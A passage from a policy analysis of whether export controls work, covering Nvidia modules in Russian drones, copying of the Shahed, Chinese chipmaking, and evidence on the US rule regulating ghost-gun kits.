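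Jackson writes that few people have publicly tried to trace the modules in Russian weapons. Serial records would not stop a shipment, and the last recorded buyer may have resold the module in good faith. But if several recovered modules were traced to the same company, Nvidia would have good grounds to stop supplying it. Russian builders could respond by removing the markings or by switching to boards that nobody tracks.

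A software lock would stop a module from working until Nvidia had approved it. A single check at first use would show only where somebody had first switched the module on. Repeated checks would be an obstacle for drones like those in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna and so no obvious way to contact a server during flight. But they would also stop a robot in a mine or a harvester in a field without reception. Location checks suit data-centre chips but not modules for much the same reason.

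A lock that checked the software instead of the location would have to distinguish military from civilian uses, and a program that finds trucks in aerial pictures for a weapon could also suit a traffic survey. Locks added by an update would not affect modules whose owners never installed it. A fault in the approval system could shut down thousands of honest customers' machines at once. Russia could buy boards without locks, and so could any customer worried about such a fault.

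The last option is to lower the threshold for AI chips. To cover the Orin NX, the United States would have to cut it from 4,800 to below 1,256 and drop the exemption for smaller products made for other markets. Officials would then have to process licence applications for many ordinary gaming graphics cards. The lower threshold would still miss the Lancet's Jetson TX2, which Nvidia rated at about 1.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a score of about 21. A threshold low enough to include the TX2 would also cover most recent smartphones.

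### What builders could use instead

Other small computers are already common in Russian drones. A Telegram channel linked to Ukraine's armed forces claims that more than 40,000 Raspberry Pi boards, cheap general-purpose computers made in Britain, have gone into drones used against Ukraine. Litnarovych relays the claim in *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Santions* and adds that Russia reportedly began fitting the boards to Gerans in 2023. Ukrainian military intelligence found a newer Raspberry Pi in the Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version of the Molniya, next to a Chinese mini PC running Windows 11.

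If the Telegram channel is right, Russia can get small computers in bulk, but they may not be able to do a Jetson's job. The channel describes the Geran's boards as part of its telemetry and onboard electronics, not as a system for recognising targets. A Raspberry Pi can run image-recognition models, but without a powerful AI processor it has to use simpler ones or process fewer images a second. Russian developers had put a Raspberry Pi and a Chinese mini PC in one version of the Molniya, yet they used Jetsons in the autonomous version, so they probably thought Jetsons were worth the trouble of getting.

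Chinese companies also sell embedded modules with their own AI processors. Weapons developers would need time to switch to one. The Lancet's system, for example, uses Nvidia's software as well as its hardware. But they would have to adapt their programs only once, and a harsh American restriction would give them a reason to start. That is an argument for milder measures such as checks on bulk orders, backed by serial records, which could make it slower to equip thousands of drones without driving lawful customers to Chinese suppliers.

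None of the five options would take away a trained model that Russia already has. A model is a file, so developers can copy a working one to every new drone. Each drone still needs its own computer, so a shortage of modules would limit how many drones could use the model. Other people may also be able to copy it. Some of the AI-equipped drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and anyone who recovers an unencrypted module in working order may be able to copy the model on it.

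## Whether a copied device brings the capability with it

Hardware is harder to copy than a model file. A government that captures a drone, or a company that smuggles in an AI chip, has one working device but may not know how to make another or use the first one well. A single leaked unit may be enough to defeat an export control if copying is easy, but if copying is hard, the exporting country can lose some units and keep most of its advantage.

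### The dispute over imitation

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in defence technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that advanced weapons are hard to copy and have become harder to copy as weapons have grown more complex since the late nineteenth century. They accept that globalisation and better communications spread knowledge, but think the added complexity outweighs this. They therefore challenge the assumption that a rising state can catch up cheaply by free riding on the leader's research.

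In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the brothers argue that an imitator now needs a far more advanced industrial base than imitators once did. They say it also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. In a modern weapons programme, this knowledge is spread across a great many people, and stolen blueprints leave most of it out.

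Mauro Gilli gives examples of tiny mistakes with very large consequences, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a slight change in the chemistry of a rubber seal. Even a perfect part may corrode because of the metal next to it. He said in 2019 that China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the past decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, he said, and its engineers did not know why.

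Andrea and Mauro Gilli tested their theory that complex weapons are hard to copy on Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War and on China's J-20 stealth fighter. If copying were easy, China should have succeeded, because it had foreign investment, enormous trade and extensive industrial espionage. If China struggled, poorer countries should struggle more. But a stealth fighter is among the most complex weapons, so the case is weak evidence about how hard it is to copy a propeller drone built from commercial electronics.

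In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz starts from the adopter instead. He argues that a new way of fighting spreads depending on whether adopters have the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A weapon should therefore spread quickly if it is cheap and fits existing habits, and slowly if it is expensive and requires a new kind of force. He and the Gillis have argued in print, first over suicide terrorism (Gilli and Gilli, 2015, *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*) and later over China (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*).

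The two sides agree that organisation matters and that stealth aircraft are hard to copy. They disagree mainly about how much easier civilian technology has made everything else. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) lists three barriers that once largely limited precision strike (hitting distant targets accurately) to the United States: a country needed sensors, launch platforms and guided munitions all at once; most of these were very expensive; and using them required highly trained people and a doctrine. Horowitz and Schwartz think that better manufacturing, commercial satellites, autonomy and wider knowledge of guidance have since made basic precision strike possible for weak states and armed groups. They call the result "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons.

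Horowitz and Schwartz's own data support the Gillis on expensive technologies. They scored countries on the sophistication of eight technologies, including submarines, fighter aircraft and satellites, and found that the United States had kept a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. Few countries had managed to compete on quality.

### How the predictions of 2016 turned out

The Gillis made their most testable forecasts about drones. Their academic article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) called concerns about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated". They gave the details in a shorter essay in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016).

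| The Gillis' view in 2016 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Only the richest and most advanced countries will field drones that affect the global distribution of military power | Iran, Russia and Ukraine make effective drones in very large numbers; the effect on global power is still arguable |
| Turkish and Iranian drones do not seem very reliable | Several African governments bought Turkey's TB2; Russia bought Iran's Shahed and then built its own |
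| Wars between states fought with drones are not viable now or in the near future | Drones have been central to the war in Ukraine since 2022 and to the war with Iran in 2026 |
| Mortars and car bombs are more cost-effective for armed groups | Wrong in Myanmar and the Red Sea; closer to the truth in much of Africa until 2023 |
| Simple countermeasures work against existing drones | Partly right: defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80% of a Shahed barrage |

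Most of these forecasts did badly, although "near future" is vague enough to cover the six years before Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) still took a sceptical position in spring 2022, a few months before the first Shaheds arrived in Russia.

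The reasoning behind the forecasts was better than the forecasts. The Gillis were thinking of aircraft like the American Reaper, a reusable drone that a crew flies by satellite link. They pointed out that most countries lacked the satellites and command centres to control a drone much beyond 100 km, and that France had given up on building its own and bought Reapers in 2013. But an early Shahed needed no such link, because it flew to a fixed point and could not change course after launch. The Gillis were probably right about how hard a Reaper is to build and operate, but wrong to assume that drone warfare required one.

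Horowitz's theory fits drones better, but he is not a neutral judge of them. He worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, where his office pushed for money to develop an American copy of the Shahed.

### The Shahed, copied with and without permission

Russia had the designer's help in building its version of Iran's drones. According to Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*, Russia received its first Iranian drones in 2022 under a $1.7 billion deal, and in early 2023 Iran sent hundreds more in pieces for Russian workers to assemble. The factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, then moved to local production. In July 2023, only about 11 months after the first shipment, Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of two drones in Ukraine and concluded that Russia had begun to build its own version.

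Assembling kits first is a sensible way to acquire tacit knowledge, since workers learn the order of the steps and the common faults before they have to make the parts. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in its analysis of the factory that Iran transferred production technology as well as drones. Russia's speed is therefore good evidence that an industrial state can learn to build a weapon of this complexity from a willing teacher, but weaker evidence about a copier who has only the wreckage.

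The American drone is the better case for that. LUCAS, short for Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a Shahed reverse-engineered without help from anyone in Iran. Horowitz described its history to Altman (2026) in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*. The United States obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024, and the proposal for a copy reached his office that May. He recalls the cost as tens of millions of dollars, a very small sum for the Pentagon. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, built the drone.

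LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, took 18 months to get through the Pentagon's acquisition system (Horowitz and Kahn, *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, 2026). American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran, which replied with a wave of Shaheds (Defense One, *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*, 2026). Copying the drone was evidently not the hard part. But the United States had the world's most advanced aerospace industry, so LUCAS does not show that a poor country could copy the Shahed from one captured drone.

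### From a working copy to mass production

Building thousands took Russia longer than building the first few. The available figures count different things, and most come from Ukrainian officials or from analysts who rely on Ukrainian data:

| Period | What the figure counts | Drones per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2024 | Shahed-type drones made at Alabuga | At least 590 |
| 2025 | Shahed-type drones built in Russia | Nearly 3,000 |
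| Summer to December 2025 | Launches against Ukraine, including decoys | About 5,340 |
| 2026 | Russia's state order, including decoys | More than 8,300 |
| August 2026 | Jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones built | About 3,000 |

Outside forecasters underestimated this growth. In September 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) thought Alabuga could supply another 4,700 drones by September 2025 if foreign electronics kept arriving. At the production rate reported for 2025, Russia would build that many in under two months.

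Russia's state order rose from about 12,000 drones in 2024 to more than 100,000 in 2026, according to the deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence in Odessa Journal's *Vadym Skibitsky* (2026). The 2026 order works out at about 270 drones a day across all types, so Russia's advertised goal of up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day looks more like propaganda than a production plan.

Growth has not been steady either. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that launches had stayed roughly flat since the start of summer 2025, and that only 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched in December were strike drones. The analysis suggests that production had reached its limit or that essential components were in short supply. Launch figures alone cannot rule out that Russia was saving drones for larger attacks. If components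 were the limit, the controls described earlier mattered more at this stage than at the start, when Russia needed parts for only a few hundred drones.

By then Russia was no longer just copying. It has gone through several jet-powered versions, and Aris's *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (2026) reports that it had stopped making the Geran-3 by August 2026. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* attributes this pace to constant feedback from the battlefield and argues that the United States is not organised to match it. Some of what Russia has learned may now be reaching Iran, as Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) reports that Russia has begun to re-export drones there.

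The American experience supports CSIS's point about organisation. In March 2026 Horowitz and Kahn could not say how many LUCAS drones the United States was able to make. In November the Pentagon was still paying for a demonstration of how to build them. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract for Machina, a California company, to prove that its robots can build the drone at remote sites. If that works, some of the know-how that factory workers now supply will be built into the machines. The Gillis considered a similar possibility with 3D printing in 2019 and expected it to help with some components, but not with engines, radars or whole weapons.

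Smaller drones show the gap more clearly. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's $1.1 billion drone programme, told Reuters that Ukraine would make roughly 500,000 small attack drones a month in 2026 (*Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). His programme will have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027, about 12 days of Ukrainian production. New rules that require American parts have made the job harder.

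The Australian Army Research Centre counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million in 2025. Horowitz and Schwartz rank Ukraine's economy about 57th in the world, so money cannot explain why it is so far ahead of the United States. Foreign aid, Chinese parts and the pressure of an invasion explain a good deal, and so does organisation. Horowitz says the American military had spent decades buying small numbers of the best systems and took time to see the value of second-best ones.

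### Armed groups and adapted commercial drones

Most armed groups do not copy drones, because they can buy them. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), written with Conflict Armament Research, identifies six ways groups get drones, and commercial purchase is the main one. Advanced military capabilities were out of reach for many groups, though some were trying to set up local workshops and some had shared knowledge with others. Many of the report's figures rest on answers from only 21 states, whose governments may not know, or may not want to admit, what happens on their territory.

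Groups that owned drones did not necessarily use them to attack. The states in the UN study seldom reported that groups had armed their drones; the most common use was surveillance. *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups*, Morais Figueiredo's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found the same in Africa, based on public reports of incidents from January 2018 to June 2023. The groups mostly flew quadcopters to watch targets or film propaganda, and had not yet used armed drones for strikes. None seemed to have a well-funded drone programme.

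The February 2025 attack in Burkina Faso soon made that finding outdated. Morais Figueiredo had warned that such an attack could happen, because groups in West and East Africa were reportedly trying to develop strike capabilities, and links to Islamic State and al-Qaeda seemed to help them learn. This fits Goxho's view that much of what spreads is know-how.

*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. If access to the hardware were enough, attacks should be more evenly spread, since people can order the same quadcopters almost anywhere. The Houthis in Yemen, among the most capable groups, had Iranian technology and now also make their own derivatives of the Shahed, according to Horowitz and Schwartz. They also control territory where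 they can run workshops, which a small clandestine cell does not.

Myanmar is the main example outside that region. Horsey, who follows the country for the International Crisis Group, calls it the most active drone theatre after Ukraine. Resistance groups adapted commercial drones and built simple fixed-wing ones. These drones were key to their unprecedented gains against the army. The army then improved its own drones and countermeasures with Chinese and Russian support, which reduced the rebels' advantage without ending it.

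*Drone usage by militant groups* (2018) argued that drone use depends on the conflict, a group's aims and its capacity to adopt the technology, and that opponents would adapt to drones as they had to earlier weapons. It is still hard to say which of those conditions matters most. Swed (2019), in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, began a dataset because researchers did not know why some groups adopt drones and others do not. Any such dataset depends on public reports, which probably miss most surveillance flights.

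### Counterfeit parts and rebuilt graphics cards

A counterfeit can have the right name and still lack the capability. Counterfeits range from used chips with a new date printed on them to packages that do nothing. Some are evidently good enough, though, because the parts that Conflict Armament Research confirmed as fakes came from working weapons.

Buying from unknown sellers can be very unreliable. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office ordered 16 military-grade electronic parts through internet trading platforms, and none was legitimate. The test was small and is now old, and the orders were for rare or obsolete parts and part numbers that did not exist. It shows that sellers were willing to supply fakes, but it did not measure what share of ordinary chips is counterfeit or how often counterfeits fail.

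A rough calculation shows why the failure rate of fake chips matters more than their number. Suppose a drone has 70 Western-branded chips and 30% of them, or 21, are fake, the share that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner has suggested. If any failure brings the drone down, as in the earlier example of a drone with 100 parts, about 81% of drones survive when each fake has a 1% chance of failing. With a 10% chance, only 11% survive, and the factory would almost certainly notice. So if the commissioner's estimate is about right, either most of the fakes work fairly well or Russian factories test their parts and throw out the bad ones. Investigators can't tell which from wreckage, because they only see parts from drones that flew. If the factories are testing, sanctions are adding to their costs in a way that wreckage doesn't show.

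Rebuilt graphics cards are different because the processor inside is usually genuine. Since late 2023, reporters have described workshops in China that move processors from Nvidia gaming cards onto new boards suited to servers, often with more memory. The best-known example is the RTX 4090, which the US chip rules of October 2023 restricted. Its performance score under those rules is about 5,300, just above the threshold and about a third of the H100's score.

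Extra memory lets a card hold a larger AI model, so the rebuilt version is more useful for running models than the original. But the workshop cannot make the processor faster, and the RTX 4090 lacks the fast links that connect data-centre chips to each other. A few rebuilt cards can serve a small company's customers quite well, but thousands of them would be a poor substitute for a cluster of H100s when training a large model. The workshops also depend on a supply of Nvidia cards, because they reuse the chip rather than replicate it.

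### Chinese chips and the machines that make them

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI accelerators, has relied on another company's factory for some of its chips. US rules have barred it since 2020 from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. In October 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government restricted exports to it in January 2025.

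Estimates published in 2025 range from two to three million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so two million would make a million accelerators if none were lost in packaging. On paper, a 910C does about 80% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. A million of them would equal about 800,000 H100s by that measure, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The real total would be lower because packaging losses are significant and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

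None of this gave Huawei the ability to make such dies. Each die gave Huawei the benefit of TSMC's skill, but the supply ended when TSMC stopped shipping. Huawei could use its stock while SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, tried to increase production with older equipment.

The dies are also useless without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Each 910C needs eight stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, but Chinese buyers had stocked up beforehand. In 2025 industry analysts expected memory to become the tighter limit on Huawei's output once that stock ran down, because the main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, was still working towards producing it in volume.

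The hardest thing to copy is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Netherlands has not licensed any for export to China. In December 2025 journalists reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Its builders included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought on the second-hand market. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government reportedly wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

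The evidence partly supports both sides of the scholarly dispute. The laboratory needed the engineers as well as the parts, as the Gillis would expect, and moving from a prototype to commercial production can take many years. ASML took about 18, from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. But engineers can take their tacit knowledge to a new employer. China could also study a machine that already worked, so it may need much less time than ASML did. The Gillis argue that imitation takes long experience, not that it is impossible.

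### What a buyer gets with the object

The buyer of a finished accelerator gets nearly all of its computing power at once. Running it takes electricity, software and some skilled staff, which large Chinese companies have. An embedded module or a commercial quadcopter used for surveillance also gives its buyer nearly all of its capability at once. Each of these goods that gets through a control is a real loss, but only of that unit, because the buyer cannot use it to make more.

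The Shahed drone is an intermediate case. An industrial state can copy the design within a year or two, so controls on the finished drone soon lose their value against such a state. The state then needs a steady supply of engines and electronics, and a factory that can assemble drones in the thousands. An armed group, by contrast, usually needs people who know how to turn a commercial drone into a reliable weapon, and a safe place to work.

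Having a device helps least with copying the most advanced hardware. Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC but did not learn from them how to make dies, and even a team of experienced engineers with second-hand parts had only a prototype machine that could not yet print a chip. Controls on chipmaking tools, their spare parts and the engineers who maintain them should therefore stay effective longer than controls on the chips, though they don't affect chips already in China.

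## Whether regulating gun kits reduced homemade guns

In August 2022 the United States began to regulate gun kits, which buyers finish at home. Until then, American companies could sell pistol kits without a licence, a serial number or a background check, because federal regulators did not treat the unfinished gun as a gun. Police recover many homemade guns and count them, so this control is easier to evaluate than the controls on AI chips, although the figures also have problems.

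### What the rule requires

The rule, from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can "readily" complete it, and applies the same test to unfinished frames and receivers. Sellers must hold a federal licence, add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions*. But as The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, points out, anyone who may legally own a gun can still buy a kit. People may also still make guns for their own use, generally without a serial number.

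ATF judges what counts as "readily" by weighing eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and expense needed to finish the gun (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). California and the campaign group Giffords thought the agency was too lenient about rifles, because it counted an unfinished AR-15 receiver as a firearm only if the seller included tools or jigs to finish it. They sued and won in 2024. An appeals court threw the case out in August 2026 because they had not shown that the policy harmed them (Stempel, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*, 2026).

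Gun-rights groups and kit sellers challenged the rule in court. In November 2023 a federal appeals court found that ATF had no authority to adopt it, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court strikes down ATF ‘ghost gun’ rule* (2023). The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule during the appeal, then upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The challengers had contested the rule as a whole, so the justices had to decide only whether the Gun Control Act of 1968 lets ATF regulate at least some kits and unfinished frames. They did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

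Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas ruled against ATF on that question on 17 August 2026. He held that key parts of the rule were too vague, because a seller could not tell when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm. He also held that they violated the right to bear arms, since Americans had a long tradition of making their own guns. His injunction protects Defense Distributed, a Texas company that sells gun-making products, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, including people who join later.

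The rule still applies to everyone else, but it may change. The Trump administration defended it in court, yet ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* said in May 2026 that the agency was still reviewing its more technically difficult rules and would publish a proposal if it decided on changes. The rule now requires dealers to keep their records indefinitely, but ATF has already proposed shortening this to 20 or 30 years, according to Mondaq. There seems to be no public report of an appeal against O'Connor's decision. In a different gun case, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal, according to CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026).

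### What the national figures count

Police recovered 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023 and reported them to ATF, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. The annual number grew quickly until 2022 and then rose by less than 1% in 2023, the first full year of the rule on gun kits.

That total includes things that are not guns. ATF also counts conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, and these roughly doubled in 2023. The last two columns of the table subtract them:

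| Year | Total reported | Change | Conversion devices | Total without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | | 658 | 5,268 | |
| 2020 | 8,504 | +44% | 148 | 8,356 | +59% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | +127% | 1,542 | 17,731 | +112% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | +41% | 2,924 | 24,308 | +37% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | +1% | 5,816 | 21,674 | −11% |

So homemade guns probably fell in 2023, while the published total rose slightly. The 11% fall is approximate because ATF's figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown by type lists 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 together, but its annual counts for those years include 8,740 conversion devices alone. If the published total includes only the 6,296 items, split between the years in the same proportion as the annual counts, the fall was about 7%.

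The published totals can be very misleading. North Dakota's count rose from 17 in 2017–2021 to 998 in 2022–2023. The state also reported 980 conversion devices between 2019 and 2023, so nearly all of the increase must have come from these devices rather than pistol kits.

The figures also depend on what police choose to report. According to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, traced guns are not a random sample, and tracing practice varies between police forces. Officers were learning to recognise homemade guns during these years, which would raise the count even if the number of guns had not changed. The true fall in 2023 may therefore have been larger than 11%.

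### California and the cities

California is the most useful case because it had the most homemade guns, more than half of the national total from 2017 to 2021. Police there recovered nearly 11,000 in 2021, and The Trace reports that the number had fallen by more than 23% by 2023, which implies about 8,400 that year. ATF's figures for California are higher, averaging 10,562 a year for 2022 and 2023, and are hard to reconcile with the fall in the state's count. Conversion devices cannot explain the difference, since California reported only 305 in five years.

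Several cities recorded falls too. Twenty cities asked the Supreme Court to keep the rule, and their brief gave counts for both 2022 and 2023 for seven of them. The number of ghost guns recovered in those seven cities fell by about a fifth, from 1,358 to 1,090. Cities with rising numbers had less reason to join the brief. In Baltimore, the number fell from 516 in 2022 to 309 in 2024, but officials there credited federal, state and local restrictions together, according to Good Morning America. Maryland had banned some kit sales.

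The largest percentage fall comes from Everytown (2025), a campaign group that favours stricter gun laws. In data it collected from 52 cities, recoveries of guns made from Polymer80 kits fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Polymer80 had been the country's largest kit maker and had effectively closed by 2024. Buyers could have switched to other kits, but a rival would have had to grow enormously to replace Polymer80, which had supplied more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered between 2017 and 2021.

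While the Supreme Court case was pending, The Trace checked 12 online retailers known for selling gun kits and found at least four still offering them. A former ATF expert thought those retailers were probably breaking the rule.

### How much of the fall was due to the rule

Violent crime was falling anyway. Preliminary data for 2024 showed a 17.5% decline in murder, according to ATF, and fewer crimes usually mean fewer recovered guns of every type. Ordinary guns from the same state can serve as a rough comparison group:

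effect of kit controls ≈ change in ghost-gun recoveries − change in recoveries of guns with serial numbers

In California, recoveries of ghost guns fell by about 23%, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers stayed fairly stable. A general fall in crime or less active policing should have reduced both, so most of the drop probably has a cause specific to ghost guns.

The comparison cannot show whether the federal rule was that cause. California passed its own strict law in 2022, and its recoveries had already begun to fall that year. The federal rule was in force for only the last four months of 2022. By January 2025, at least 17 states had laws on homemade guns. Polymer80 was also fighting lawsuits.

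Kits sold before the rule also make the timing harder to interpret. Among pistols that police linked to a shooting, the median time between the last known retail sale and recovery was 2.9 years. Nobody can calculate this delay for ghost guns because they have no sale record. If it is similar, most of the ghost guns recovered in 2023 came from kits sold before the rule. A quick fall in recoveries would then point to earlier causes, such as state action, and the rule's own effect would appear later. Everytown's *Ghost Guns* says that recoveries in California and elsewhere stayed lower through 2025, which would fit a delayed effect. However, ghost guns may reach criminals faster than ordinary pistols do, in which case the rule's effect could appear sooner.

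A stronger study would compare states by how much the federal rule changed their law. The rule should have had little extra effect in states that already had strict kit laws, and more in states that had none. Published studies have mostly examined whether ghost guns affect deaths instead. Newman (2025), in *Tracking the Untraceable*, a master's project at Duke University, found a large fall in firearm homicide after states passed kit laws and calls this strong evidence that the laws caused it. But the analysis focuses on states that passed laws and compares their populations before and after, so the national fall in homicide could explain part of the result.

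A New York University study by Silver, however, found that ghost-gun recoveries in California were associated with higher suicide rates among some groups, including men, but not with higher homicide rates, according to Gothamist's *Ghost guns tied to higher suicide rates but not homicides* (2026). The gun-rights site Bearing Arms, in *Study Claims 'Ghost Guns' Not Linked to Increase Homicides* (2026), takes this as a sign that offenders who cannot get a ghost gun get another gun. The study measured an association and did not test the rule, but the argument is plausible. Homemade guns made up only 5.4% of traced guns in 2023, according to Weingarten's *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (2025), published by another gun-rights group.

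Even if every offender who would have used an untraceable gun switched to a serialized one, the rule would still help police investigate crimes. ATF identified a purchaser for 77% of the crime guns it traced between 2017 and 2021, so investigators would usually have a name to start from. The rule can therefore reduce untraceable guns, which was one of its aims, without reducing shootings.

### The move to printed guns

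Regulating kit sales does little about guns that people print at home, because those guns don't come from kits. Everytown reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns in 20 cities rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024, an increase of about 15 per city. By comparison, Baltimore alone recovered 207 fewer ghost guns in 2024 than in 2022, and California's annual total fell by about 2,500 in two years. Printed guns have therefore replaced only a small part of the kit guns that are no longer being recovered so far.

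The growth rate is more worrying than the number of recoveries. Recoveries in the 20 cities grew by about 80% a year, and if that continued they would pass 3,000 in 2028. Part of the growth may reflect better recognition, since ATF improved its reporting form for printed guns in August 2024. Researchers in Switzerland and Canada examined more than 180 reports of crimes involving printed guns worldwide and found only eight cases in which someone fired one. Their lead author, Stefan Schaufelbühl, still expects criminals to use them more. A printed gun was allegedly the weapon in the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024.

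Some buyers may have switched to ordinary guns. Glock's share of recovered crime guns in the cities in Everytown's data rose from 18% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. But if ordinary guns had replaced most of the ghost guns no longer being recovered in California, recoveries of guns with serial numbers should have risen by around 2,000, unless falling crime offset the increase.

The spread of conversion devices suggests that controls on small parts work poorly. Federal law treats each device as a machine gun, even before anyone installs it, yet reported recoveries rose almost ninefold between 2019 and 2023. Background checks at shops do not help with a product that criminals already make and trade illegally.

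### Laws on printers and gun files

Several states now want to intervene before a gun is made. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that every 3D printer sold in the state include technology to block unlicensed gun production. TechSpot reports that California's Assembly has passed a bill requiring similar software, though it would also need approval from the state Senate and the governor to become law. New Jersey already restricts the distribution of files for printing guns.

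Kits could be controlled at the point of sale, and the printer proposals are meant to create a similar checkpoint for printed guns. A Spanish company, Print&Go, already offers a voluntary version for schools and other places with shared printers. Its software compares each print job with known gun designs, uses AI to recognise the shapes of common gun parts, and blocks the job if it finds a match.

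Making such software compulsory is much harder to justify. Gun parts are a tiny share of what people print, so most of the jobs blocked by even accurate software would be lawful. If one job in 100,000 were a gun part and the software wrongly blocked one lawful job in 1,000, it would stop about 100 lawful jobs for each gun part. Printers already in homes would not have the software. Every buyer would also pay for a feature aimed at very few people, as with a software lock on Jetson modules.

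There are constitutional objections too. O'Connor's reasoning about the tradition of making guns at home could extend to printing them. Defense Distributed has argued for years that gun files are speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected its challenge to the New Jersey law in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). But another plaintiff might do better. The court accepted that code can be protected speech, and the company lost because it had not supplied enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

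### What carries over to AI hardware

The kit market had one dominant supplier and a clear point of sale. So does the market for AI accelerators, since Nvidia dominates it and a large order has to go through a seller that can question the buyer. The comparison fits embedded modules and commodity parts less well, although a few large distributors handle much of the trade in parts.

The police powers used against homemade guns in the United States do not extend to AI hardware abroad. In November 2021 investigators searched the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin who was making and selling printed guns. They seized his printers and files, and by March 2023 he had been sentenced to 46 months. American agents cannot search a data centre in China or a drone factory in Russia. A city would also find it harder to sue a Hong Kong trading company out of business than an American kit maker with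 assets and a brand.

The buyers also differ. Individuals and small-time traffickers bought gun kits, and none of them could finance a new Polymer80. China can pay for its own chip industry, and Russia has already built factories for a drone it first imported. The kit rule also left most customers a lawful way to buy, so only people who would fail a background check or wanted no record of the purchase had a strong reason to avoid the rule. Export controls can cut off a whole country, including its ordinary companies, which leaves far more unmet demand for smugglers to supply.

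Chips are easier to control than gun kits in one respect. A pistol from 2021 will still work in 2041, so kits sold before the rule may supply criminals for decades. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones replace it, so a control that reduces new supply should affect the buyer's total computing capacity sooner.

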